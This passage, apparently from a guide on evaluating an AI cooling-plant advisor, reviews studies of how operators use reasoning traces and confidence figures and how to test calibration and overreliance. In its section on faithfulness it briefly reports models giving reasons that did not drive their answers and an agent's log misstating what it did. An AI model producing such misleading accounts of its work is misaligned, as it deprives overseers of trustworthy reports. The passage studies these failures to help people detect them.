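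Seeded errors for the cooling plant should therefore include a failed sensor query that the trace omits, a guess that looks like a measurement, and an entry that contradicts a gauge. Another good candidate is an uncertain claim that the trace later treats as established, as in a case in Chen and colleagues where a model did this with baseball statistics it had introduced with the words "I'm not sure". A few errors should be harmless, such as a wrong room name that affects nothing, because operators also need to tell which errors matter.

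### What to ask and how to score it

The tester can ask each reader to do the following, in this order:

1. Accept, change or reject the recommendation, with a clock running.
2. Rate their confidence in that decision from 1 to 7.
3. Explain what one named step contributes.
4. Say whether any step is wrong and, if so, which one.
5. Say whether the error changes what the plant should do.

The decision comes first because the fourth question prompts the reader to look for errors. Lim and colleagues asked participants which step most likely contained incorrect reasoning, with "no error" as an option. Participants suspected an error in 92% to 96% of the altered traces, depending on the format. Operators in a control room get no such prompt, so those rates are weak evidence of how often they would notice an error.

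The question about a step's role needs a definite answer. Lim and colleagues asked people which step was most important to the final answer, and people disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was between 0.11 and 0.37. A better question for the plant would be "If the outdoor temperature in step 2 were 5 °C too low, what would happen to the recommendation?" The tester can find the answer by rerunning the advisor with the corrected reading.

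Suppose 12 operators take the test. Between them they see altered traces 96 times and clean ones 192 times. They report an error 72 times (75%) when the trace is altered and 48 times (25%) when it is clean. A supplier that quoted only the 75% would overstate how well operators notice errors, because some of those reports came from general suspicion. Operators pick the right step in 45 of the altered traces (47%), which is harder to do by luck. If each trace has six steps, someone who picked one at random would be right one time in six.

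Other operators should judge the same recommendations from the plant's gauges, without a trace. If they refuse as many wrong recommendations and accept as many right ones as the operators who have the trace, the trace has not improved decisions. The tester should also compare how long the two groups take, because a trace that takes four minutes to read is no help if an operator could check the room temperatures in one minute.

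### Different tasks for operators, engineers and supervisors

A test that suits operators can be irrelevant to engineers or supervisors.

| Reader | Conditions | Main task | What to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Two minutes, the live gauges and other alarms to handle | Decide on the recommendation and name the reading most worth checking | Wrong recommendations refused, right ones accepted, and time taken |
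| Engineer | An hour, with raw logs, sensor history and the ability to rerun the advisor | Find the earliest wrong step, explain its cause and propose a repair | Correct step, correct cause, and whether the repair removes the fault |
| Supervisor | The screen as the operator saw it, with the outcome hidden at first | Judge whether the decision was reasonable and say what the record lacks | Missing evidence found, and how far the judgement moves once the outcome is known |

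Chen and colleagues asked participants to judge whether an answer was right, find the error and explain why it happened. In one case, a mathematics student used ReasonDiag on a 97-step trace to follow a wrong answer back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. This sequence of tasks suits engineers, but an operator doesn't need to trace an error to its source before refusing a setpoint.

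Supervisors need to be tested for hindsight bias. The tester can give two groups of supervisors the same trace and tell only one group that the rooms overheated. If the informed group calls the decision careless and the other group calls it reasonable, the informed group is judging the decision by its outcome.

### When the process looks reasonable

In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people worked with the agent's ordinary trace, which listed its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. They got a wrong result in 16 of 31 completed attempts across three tasks. Many found the trace long and repetitive, and several doubted the agent's work but decided not to check it.

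The second study tested three ways of condensing the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited text justified the answer with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged the results of finished runs. When the result was wrong, they gave the correct verdict 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification.

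People who accepted wrong results most often said that the process had seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong number from a page, and a flowchart shows the plan much more clearly than the number. This comparison of designs is weak because each design had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong results. The specification also took the longest, at about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for the others.

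For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight results, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the results in each set were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a small effect (Hedges' g = 0.18). People correctly rejected wrong results in 230 seconds on average, down from 271 (g = -0.65, 95% confidence interval -1.54 to 0.12). Their confidence when they accepted a wrong result rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7 (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With only 12 people, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence could be anything from negligible to very large.

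We can work out from the published averages that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with the ordinary trace and 11 of 24 with the new interface. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two right results with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. Their confidence also became less informative. With the ordinary trace, it averaged 5.0 when they accepted right results and 3.6 when they accepted wrong ones. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so a supervisor could not have used confidence to choose which accepted results to check again.

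Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to this. The interface ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The study had other limits. The researchers made the annotations by hand. Participants could also use the web freely, so many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the interfaces.

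### Simple steps, plans and very long traces

Lim and colleagues tested whether a more structured trace makes errors easier to find. They recruited 50 people through university classes and used GPT-5 to produce all the traces. Each person saw a problem in all six formats, and some of the traces contained a deliberately inserted error.

| Format | People who found it most helpful overall | Altered traces in which readers suspected an error | Right step, among readers who picked one | Clean traces wrongly questioned |
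|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Simple list of steps | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several solutions with a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| Reusable template, then solution | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

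Lim and colleagues conclude that people preferred plans and smaller questions but checked better with a simple list. The preference for plans is slight, since 13 people chose plans and 11 chose the list, and the two formats differed by only three false alarms. The strongest result is that readers almost always found the step containing the error in a simple list, but only 12 of 21 did so when a plan came first. A plan describes each calculation before the model carries it out, so one mistake may have two plausible locations. The smaller questions did nearly as well as the list, which suggests that structure alone was not the problem.

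Finding an error was also much easier than identifying its type. Across all the formats, readers named the correct type in only 43 of the 109 cases in which they had found the step containing the error. An operator can refuse a recommendation without knowing the type of error, but an engineer trying to fix the problem needs to know whether it was, for example, a false premise or a bad calculation.

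These traces averaged fewer than four steps. Some real traces are far longer, and a plain list that works well for four steps may be useless for them. Chen and colleagues annotated 13 traces containing 2,030 sentences in total. Before building their tool, they also asked nine experienced users to diagnose errors in a long trace. The users complained that repetition, abrupt jumps and self-corrections made it hard to connect a conclusion with its premises.

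Automatic error flags could shorten the search, but so far they raise many false alarms. ReasonDiag found 80% of the wrong sentences in the annotated traces, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. A simpler prompt to GPT-5 found 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. An engineer with an hour might accept two false flags for each real one to miss fewer errors, but an operator with two minutes would probably start ignoring the flags, as people do with other alarms that are usually false.

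### Traces that make people accept more

Palod and colleagues tested how a trace affects people who can't check the answer themselves. They chose participants who knew enough science to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems, and paid them a bonus for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 saw the answers either alone or with one of four additions: the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Each person judged eight answers, of which four were right and four wrong.

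| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of wrong answers among those people judged right. Answers shown without explanations had the highest rate, so removing the explanations would not have protected these readers. Arguments for and against had the lowest rate, but it was only one percentage point below that of full traces.

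Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments raised acceptance whether or not the answer was right, but their figures support this only for one-sided arguments. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The paper also describes arguments for and against as the only format that helped people tell right answers from wrong. But full traces helped about as much, although they made people more willing to accept answers overall. Calculated from the pooled rates, d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong, is about 0.57 for full traces, 0.54 for arguments for and against, and 0.16 for bare answers. The fall in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could also have arisen by chance in groups of 25.

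False trust depends on how often the AI is wrong, so these rates don't carry over to the cooling plant. If people accepted right and wrong recommendations as often as they did in the study, but the advisor was right 80% of the time, false trust would be about 18% with bare answers and 15% with either full traces or arguments for and against. A supplier could lower the figure just by testing recommendations that the AI is more likely to get right.

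Arguments against an answer can also be uninformative. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against it listed mistakes that someone might make, such as mishandling a substitution. A setpoint trace that warned every time that "sensor data may be inaccurate" would be just as useless. An objection helps an operator when it identifies something to check, such as a thermometer in room 4 that last reported three hours ago.

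Explanations weakened good judgement in a setting closer to a control room. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to audit 20 verdicts by a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was right on 14 and wrong on six. Participants recorded a decision before and after using their assigned interface. One group saw only the system's verdict. A second had a dashboard that showed which measurements had most influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. A third could question a chat assistant that described the same analyses in sentences.

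Average accuracy was 62% without explanations, 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the assistant. Accepting every system verdict would have scored 70%, so neither kind of explanation did much better than blind acceptance. Relative self-reliance (RSR), the share of cases in which people kept a correct first judgement when the system was wrong, was 57% without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the assistant. Yet average trust ratings were almost identical for the dashboard (4.20) and the assistant (4.23).

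Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent sentences made wrong advice easier to accept, while the dashboard showed more of the raw evidence. Their published significance tests compare all three groups at once, so they don't establish that the assistant was worse than the dashboard. The participants had experience with AI, but not necessarily with drones or network security, and they audited alerts after the event instead of responding during an attack.

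### Making a check cheap enough to do

Researchers had found similar effects before language models wrote the explanations. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Fok and Weld later argued, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), that explanations help people decide only when they let them verify the answer. For example, an operator can check "The hottest room is at 22.5 °C on gauge R4" in seconds, but "Mild weather makes 9 °C safe" gives them nothing to verify.

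A check also has to be worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided. If an operator must open three menus to find gauge R4, a trace that mentions the gauge probably won't lead the operator to check it.

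Cognitive forcing is another way to encourage checking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several forms, including asking people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and making them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a supplier who chose by user satisfaction would probably discard the most effective one. Deciding first also takes time, which an operator may have for an overnight change of 2 °C but not during a pump failure.

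People do not always check an agent's recommendations more carefully when they see more of its reasoning. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright and colleagues, 2016), people guided a simulated military convoy with help from a route-planning agent that was right about two-thirds of the time. Those who saw some of the agent's reasoning performed better and followed its wrong suggestions less often than those who saw none. With still more reasoning on the display, performance fell and automation bias rose again. A test should therefore compare several amounts of detail, not just a full trace with none.

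### Whether the trace shows what drove the recommendation

A trace is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the output. Readers can confirm that every statement in a trace is true and still not know whether the trace is faithful. For example, the advisor might recommend 9 °C because most past nights with that load ended at 9 °C, while its trace cites an accurate weather forecast.

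A language model produces its reasoning the same way it produces other text, by predicting one piece after another. Training that rewards right answers does not by itself make the model describe how it reached them. In one experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but they gave other reasons for the choice and did not mention the pattern. Palod and colleagues add that leading developers appear to show users summaries of the reasoning, so the text on the screen may not be what the model wrote.

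An unfaithful trace can still be useful to an operator if it points to a real reading that would reveal a bad recommendation. It is more dangerous for an engineer, who might replace the weather feed because of it and find that the advisor makes the same mistake the next night.

Engineers can partly test whether a trace gives the real reasons for a recommendation by changing the inputs. For example, they can run the advisor again with the outdoor temperature 5 °C higher and everything else the same. If the recommendation changes but the trace never mentions temperature, the trace omits a factor that mattered. If the trace relies heavily on temperature but no plausible value changes the recommendation, the stated reason is probably not the real one. They should repeat each run, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

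Nguyen and colleagues used a numerical version of this test. Their dashboard ranked the measurements that had most influenced each verdict. To check the ranking, they replaced the top k measurements with other realistic values and calculated how far the model's probability for its original verdict fell:

fall for k = original probability − average probability after replacing the top k measurements

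They averaged the falls for k = 1 to 5. If the cooling advisor's trace names load and weather as its main reasons, engineers can replace those readings and see how far its confidence in 9 °C falls. They should compare this with the fall from replacing two readings that the trace does not name. If the two falls are about equal, the named reasons don't show which readings mattered. The method tests how much the inputs matter, but cannot show whether the model followed the intermediate steps in its trace.

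The log of actions is easier to verify. The plant's software can record which sensors the advisor queried, when they responded and which commands followed. The trace should take these entries directly from that record and clearly label any explanation the model wrote. The participant who believed the food order held three items had trusted the agent's own log, although the browser showed only two.

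### Signs that a trace is failing

Each result below suggests a change worth trying. After making it, the tester should repeat the test with fresh traces, because it can improve one result without improving another.

| Result | Likely problem | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Readers call the trace clear but make no better decisions than people without it | It persuades them without giving them anything to check | Put a current, checkable reading beside each important claim |
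| Readers notice that something is wrong but pick the wrong step | The plan is separate from the work, or one step combines several claims | Give each result next to its evidence, in short steps |
| Readers accept wrong recommendations because the process looked reasonable | The overview hides mistakes in carrying it out | Show failed queries, guesses and assumptions before the plan |
| Readers are as confident in the mistakes they accept as in their correct acceptances | Ticks or polished wording make unchecked claims look verified | Tick only what separate software has confirmed, and mark missing evidence as missing |
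| Readers question many clean traces | Warnings are too general or too frequent | Keep only warnings that name something to check |
| Operators run out of time or ignore the trace | It is too long for the decision | Show the main reason and one reading to check, with the rest a click away |
| People abandon correct first judgements after reading | The explanation carries more weight than their own evidence | For large changes, ask for a decision before showing the recommendation |
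| Engineers fix the stated cause and the fault returns | The trace is unfaithful or incomplete | Test its reasons by changing inputs, and log actions separately |

Some of these changes conflict if everyone uses the same screen. For example, shortening the trace for operators may remove the failed query an engineer needs to find. It is usually better to keep one complete record, build separate views of it for operators and engineers, and test each view with the people who will use it.

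## Testing whether confidence is calibrated and whether operators use it

An operator with no time to read the trace still sees the confidence figure. Testers should first compare that figure with the plant's records, then find out how operators interpret it.

### Comparing the figure with the record

The tester should decide what counts as correct before looking at any outcomes. In the cooling plant, a correct change must save energy and keep the rooms cool, so confidence percentages that give only the chance of keeping the rooms cool will look too high.

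The tester then groups the recommendations by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share that were right. Suppose the advisor in the earlier example gave 50 of its 100 recommendations a confidence of 90% and the other 50 a confidence of 70%. In the first group 42 (84%) were right, and in the second 38 (76%) were right. The advisor was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, by six percentage points each. Its average confidence was 80%, the same as its overall accuracy, so comparing only the averages would have hidden both errors.

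A reliability diagram plots the share that were right against stated confidence, with one point for each group. Perfectly calibrated points lie on the diagonal. Here the 90% group falls below it and the 70% group above it. Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to a single number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.84| + 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.76| = 0.06

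The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (42 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.9² + 38 × 0.3² + 12 × 0.7²) ÷ 100 = 0.162

Lower scores are better on both measures. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. For a yes-or-no question, the result is twice that of the version that counts only one outcome, so a supplier should say which version it used.

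With 42 of 50 recommendations right (84%), the sample is too small to refute the claim of 90% confidence. The 95% interval runs from about 71.5% to 91.7%, which includes 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated advisor would show an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04 on average in a sample like this one, by chance. If 126 of 150 had been right, also 84%, the interval would run from 77% to 89% and exclude 90%. A tester needs about 225 recommendations at that confidence level to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point gap.

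Real systems usually give many different percentages, so the tester has to group them into ranges. Wide ranges can hide errors. If recommendations marked 81% and 99% are equally common and both are right 90% of the time, a range from 80% to 100% will look perfectly calibrated.

### Calibrated figures that tell operators nothing

An advisor that marked every recommendation 80% would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but that figure would not help an operator decide which recommendations to check. A useful figure must also be higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, usually with ties counted as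 half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Advisor | Record | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 42 of 50 right at 90%, 38 of 50 at 70% | 0.06 | 0.162 | 0.56 |
| Always says 80% | 80 of 100 right | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Separates its cases well | 49 of 50 right at 98%, 31 of 50 at 62% | 0 | 0.128 | 0.78 |

The advisor that always reports 80% confidence has a slightly better Brier score than the advisor in the example, because the score combines calibration with the ability to separate cases. Reporting the overall average every time gives a score of 0.160. For the advisor in the example, miscalibration adds 0.0036, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Separating the cases subtracts only 0.0016, the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and 80%, so the final score is 0.162, which is slightly worse.

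### Where the percentage comes from, and how to correct it

Developers can get a confidence figure from a language model in several ways. Steyvers and colleagues read the probabilities that models assigned to the possible answers. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models for a whole number from 0 to 100 after they had answered, and found that this number followed the model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer was correct. Earlier studies disagree about which method is better. Steyvers and colleagues cite work in which asking the model was less accurate than reading its internal probabilities, while Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, cite work in which the stated figure could be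 better calibrated. Testers should therefore test the number that operators see, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the prompt.

Engineers can often correct miscalibrated confidence figures without changing the recommendations much. Nizri and colleagues used isotonic regression, which uses past outcomes to adjust the model's percentages without reversing their order. On rain forecasts, it cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, while accuracy stayed close to 79.5%. In the cooling plant, the same method would change 90% to 84% and 70% to 76%. With only 50 cases at each level, the new figures might reflect chance, so engineers should check them on recommendations they did not use to make the correction.

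### Heatwaves and other rare conditions

An advisor can be well calibrated over a whole year but poorly calibrated when it matters most. The advisor that was right 90% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time in heatwaves, could mark every recommendation 90% and be perfectly calibrated over the year, even though its confidence would be 30 points too high in heatwaves. The tester should compare confidence with accuracy separately for each condition in which the advisor might behave differently, such as heatwaves, sensor faults and chiller repairs, and choose those conditions before seeing the results.

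Rare conditions provide little data. If a year has only ten heatwave recommendations and eight are right, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 49% to 94%. The tester can add cases by running the advisor on records of earlier heatwaves or in a simulator, although a simulator may leave out whatever makes real heatwaves difficult. Until there are enough cases, the screen should mark the advisor's confidence percentage as untested in these conditions.

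The display can also warn operators that a case is unusual. In their study of skin-lesion verdicts, Ventura and colleagues displayed one score for the model's verdict and a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the model's training data. In one example, the verdict score was 98 out of 100 and the reliability score was 11. A similar reliability score could alert an operator to an unfamiliar load pattern, but testers would need to check that recommendations with low scores are wrong more often.

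### Recommendations that operators refused

The log has no outcomes for refused changes, so if operators are good at spotting mistakes, the advisor looks more accurate in the log than it is. Suppose the advisor marks 50 recommendations as 90% confident, and 42 of them are right. A careful crew accepts 40 of the right ones and four of the eight wrong ones. In the log, 40 of the 44 accepted recommendations are right, or 91%, so the advisor appears well calibrated, although its true rate was 84%.

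The tester can show how much the missing outcomes matter by calculating the rate for the worst and best cases. It would be 80% if all six refused recommendations were wrong and 92% if all six were right. To narrow that range, engineers can feed the actual weather and computer load into a separate model of the plant and calculate what each refused change would have done. This suits setpoints because refusing a change doesn't alter the weather. Engineers can also try out a random fifth of the refused changes under supervision and count each one five times. For safety, they can try only changes that would do little harm if wrong, so this second method provides no evidence about the most dangerous ones.

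When outcomes are unknown, engineers can still test whether a recommendation is stable. Vardi and Sedoc propose four levels of test for choices between two options. The first repeats the same question, the second reorders or rewords it, the third adds plausible details, and the fourth changes the setting. If an advisor prefers 9 °C to 8 °C on one run and 8 °C on the next, with identical data, operators have little reason to believe its stated confidence of 90%. Across 100 questions, independent people agreed more with recommendations that passed more levels, and the relationship was statistically significant for six of the seven models tested. Agreement is weaker evidence than a known outcome, and a stable recommendation can still be wrong, for example if the advisor relies on a badly calibrated thermometer.

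### What operators think the figure means

To test operators' beliefs, the tester can ask, "Out of 100 recommendations marked 90%, how many turn out right?", repeat the question for each confidence level, and compare the answers with the record. The formula that Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, used to model such beliefs can summarise the differences:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

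Here c is the stated confidence and v is how often the person thinks the system is right. The intercept b reflects general trust, and the slope w reflects how much the person heeds c. Someone who takes every percentage at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. The record in the example corresponds to b = 0.84 and w = 0.37, so an operator who takes the figures literally overestimates how much more often the system is right at 90% confidence than at 70%.

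People who aren't shown a confidence figure have to judge the system's confidence from its wording, and they do this poorly. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people from an online panel 40 answers each from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all since superseded, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

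The researchers also tested answers that opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They then looked at the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. But these cases were picked from existing results, and no group saw only matched wording.

### Whether people notice that a figure is wrong

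In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the group, the AI's average stated confidence was 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident). Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the miscalibration. Neither group's trust ratings differed significantly from those of people with the calibrated AI.

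The wrong confidence figures still affected what people did, which a trust questionnaire would not have measured. People adopted the AI's advice 70% of the time when it was overconfident, 57% when it was calibrated and 40% when it was underconfident. The advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the AI was calibrated, but only 7.2 when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident.

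Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence. In their study, 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour in a set of dots. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. They found out after each judgement whether they were correct. Accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten with an overconfident AI, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. People had more trouble when low confidence meant that the AI was probably right. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them failed to reach the study's learning threshold of 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials.

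These conditions were much more favourable than those in a control room. The confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect judge could have scored 97%, and feedback was immediate. At the plant, the result of an overnight change isn't known until the next morning, perhaps during another operator's shift, and operators may never learn what a refused change would have done. A supplier who claims that operators will learn to interpret the percentages should show that operators get enough feedback to do so.

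### Whether acceptance follows confidence

Operators who use the confidence figure should accept a recommendation more readily when it is marked 90% than when it is marked 70%. In the example, the operator accepted 86 of the 100 recommendations, which divide as follows.

| Stated confidence | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Advisor right when the operator had first disagreed |
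|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41 of 42 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 12 |
| 70% | 34 of 38 | 4 of 12 | 13 of 22 |

Overall, the operator accepted 96% of the recommendations marked 90% confident and 76% of those marked 70%, but also accepted seven of the eight mistakes marked 90%. In the 34 cases where the operator had first disagreed, the advisor was right 58% of the time when its confidence was 90% and 59% when it was 70%, so the stated confidence did not help in deciding who was right. Checking whether the sensor readings in the trace matched the gauges, as in the earlier analysis of these disagreements, would have helped much more.

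*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in real decisions. In its trivia tournaments, teams drawn from 23 experienced players first answered each question themselves, then saw suggestions, confidence figures and explanations from two AI systems and decided whether to use them. They made 1,440 such decisions. When people and AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's confidence was close to guessing. A tester should calculate AUC for disagreements as well as for all recommendations, because easy cases on which everyone agrees can make a confidence figure look more useful than it is.

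The table also doesn't prove that the figure caused the operator to accept more recommendations. The advisor may be more confident about easy changes, which the operator would have accepted anyway. To find out, the tester has to hide the figure from randomly chosen operators and compare their acceptance rate with that of the others.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared people who saw an AI's confidence with people who didn't. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned over $50,000 a year. After each of 40 predictions, workers could switch to the AI's. Half the workers saw the AI's confidence in the form "correct 8 times out of 10". They chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the other workers chose it about equally often at every confidence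 level.

The confidence figure did not make final decisions significantly more accurate. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. When the AI's confidence was high, people already agreed with it in most cases, so they had little to gain by switching to its answer. When its confidence was low, people found the cases hard too, and their own answers were no better than the AI's. An operator can therefore use a low figure as a reason to doubt the AI and still not have a better answer.

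Steyvers and colleagues found a similar result with multiple-choice questions. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's rejected answers were right 39% of the time. Decisions did not improve even when the wording matched the model's confidence, because participants knew too little about the subjects to correct the model.

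In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, by contrast, teams of people and AI did better than either alone on questions that played to their different strengths. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that confidence figures help most when people know things the AI does not, although the tournaments did not test the effect of the figures separately. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from telling some workers that they had information the AI lacked, namely marital status. But this information added little, since leaving it out lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

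A test at the cooling plant should therefore include recommendations where the operator knows something the advisor does not, such as a door propped open or a chiller due for repair that afternoon. It should also record whether low confidence leads operators to look for such information. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded whether participants agreed with the AI and whether they followed links or searched the internet. The plant's software could similarly record whether operators open the room gauges more often at 70% confidence than at 90%.

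Testers should also record operators' confidence in their own first decisions. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of participants' own confidence lowered the odds that they would adopt conflicting AI advice by about 42%. An operator who ignores a recommendation with a well-calibrated confidence of 90% may be surer of their own judgement. Showing them how often that judgement has been right may help more than changing the display.

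### Adjusting the figure to how people perceive it

Nizri and colleagues tested in two experiments whether better calibration changes what people do. In one, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and received a small bonus for good decisions. Each person judged 20 cases and was shown probabilities from one of five versions of the system.

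Correcting the model's calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's actions followed its predictions. The researchers then adjusted the calibrated figures using prospect theory, an account of how people perceive gains, losses and probabilities. It holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. The perceived value w of a stated probability p is:

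w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value from a survey of Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. To make people feel 90%, the display would have to show about 97%. In both experiments, the correlation between predictions and actions was significantly higher with figures adjusted in this way than with calibrated figures. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, except that people gave lower ratings to one whose outcomes were random.

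This adjustment would be risky in a control room. Matching actions more closely to predictions helps only if the predictions are accurate enough to follow, and Nizri and colleagues measured the match but not whether decisions improved. The adjustment also makes the displayed figures uncalibrated, because recommendations marked 97% would be right only 90% of the time. This would mislead an operator who had learned to read percentages correctly, and an engineer checking the log would find a deliberately introduced error.

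The evidence on overstated confidence is mixed. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstated AI confidence improved people's final accuracy. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the benefit of advice. Overstating confidence could help people who reject too much good advice and harm those who already accept too much, such as the operator who accepted seven of eight wrong recommendations marked 90% confident. Calibrated confidence is safer when a plant has both kinds of operator.

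### Telling people about the system's limitations

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants during a practice phase whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on each answer. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, compared with just over a quarter before. People misused the overconfident AI less, but they also trusted its answers less and rejected more of its good advice, although the warning was about its confidence percentage. Their results did not improve significantly.

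Ventura and colleagues tested a more specific disclosure in their skin-lesion study. One group of participants saw no examples beforehand, and three others saw confident predictions, uncertain ones or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and was also told that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the verdict. This disclosure had an inconsistent effect on how well people's ratings of individual verdicts matched the system's performance. Compared with the group that saw no examples, the fifth group's match differed significantly on three of six performance benchmarks for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. The disclosure had no clear effect on general trust once the analysis accounted for people's prior tendency to trust AI. Whether the examples were favourable or unfavourable made no significant difference.

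The introductions explained about 3% of the variation in the gap between people's case-by-case ratings and the system's performance. The set of 15 cases that a person happened to see explained about 31% for trust and 33% for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But the sets explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the gap would vary with the system's performance even if people gave much the same rating whatever they saw. Participants also did not see the correct diagnoses, so they had little chance to learn which verdicts were wrong.

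The study collected only ratings, so it cannot show whether the disclosure would have changed anyone's decisions. At the plant, testers should compare a general warning during training with a specific one beside the recommendation, such as "Outdoor sensor offline: 11 of the last 20 recommendations in this state were right". Testers should count the correct recommendations that operators reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

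### Words and sets of options

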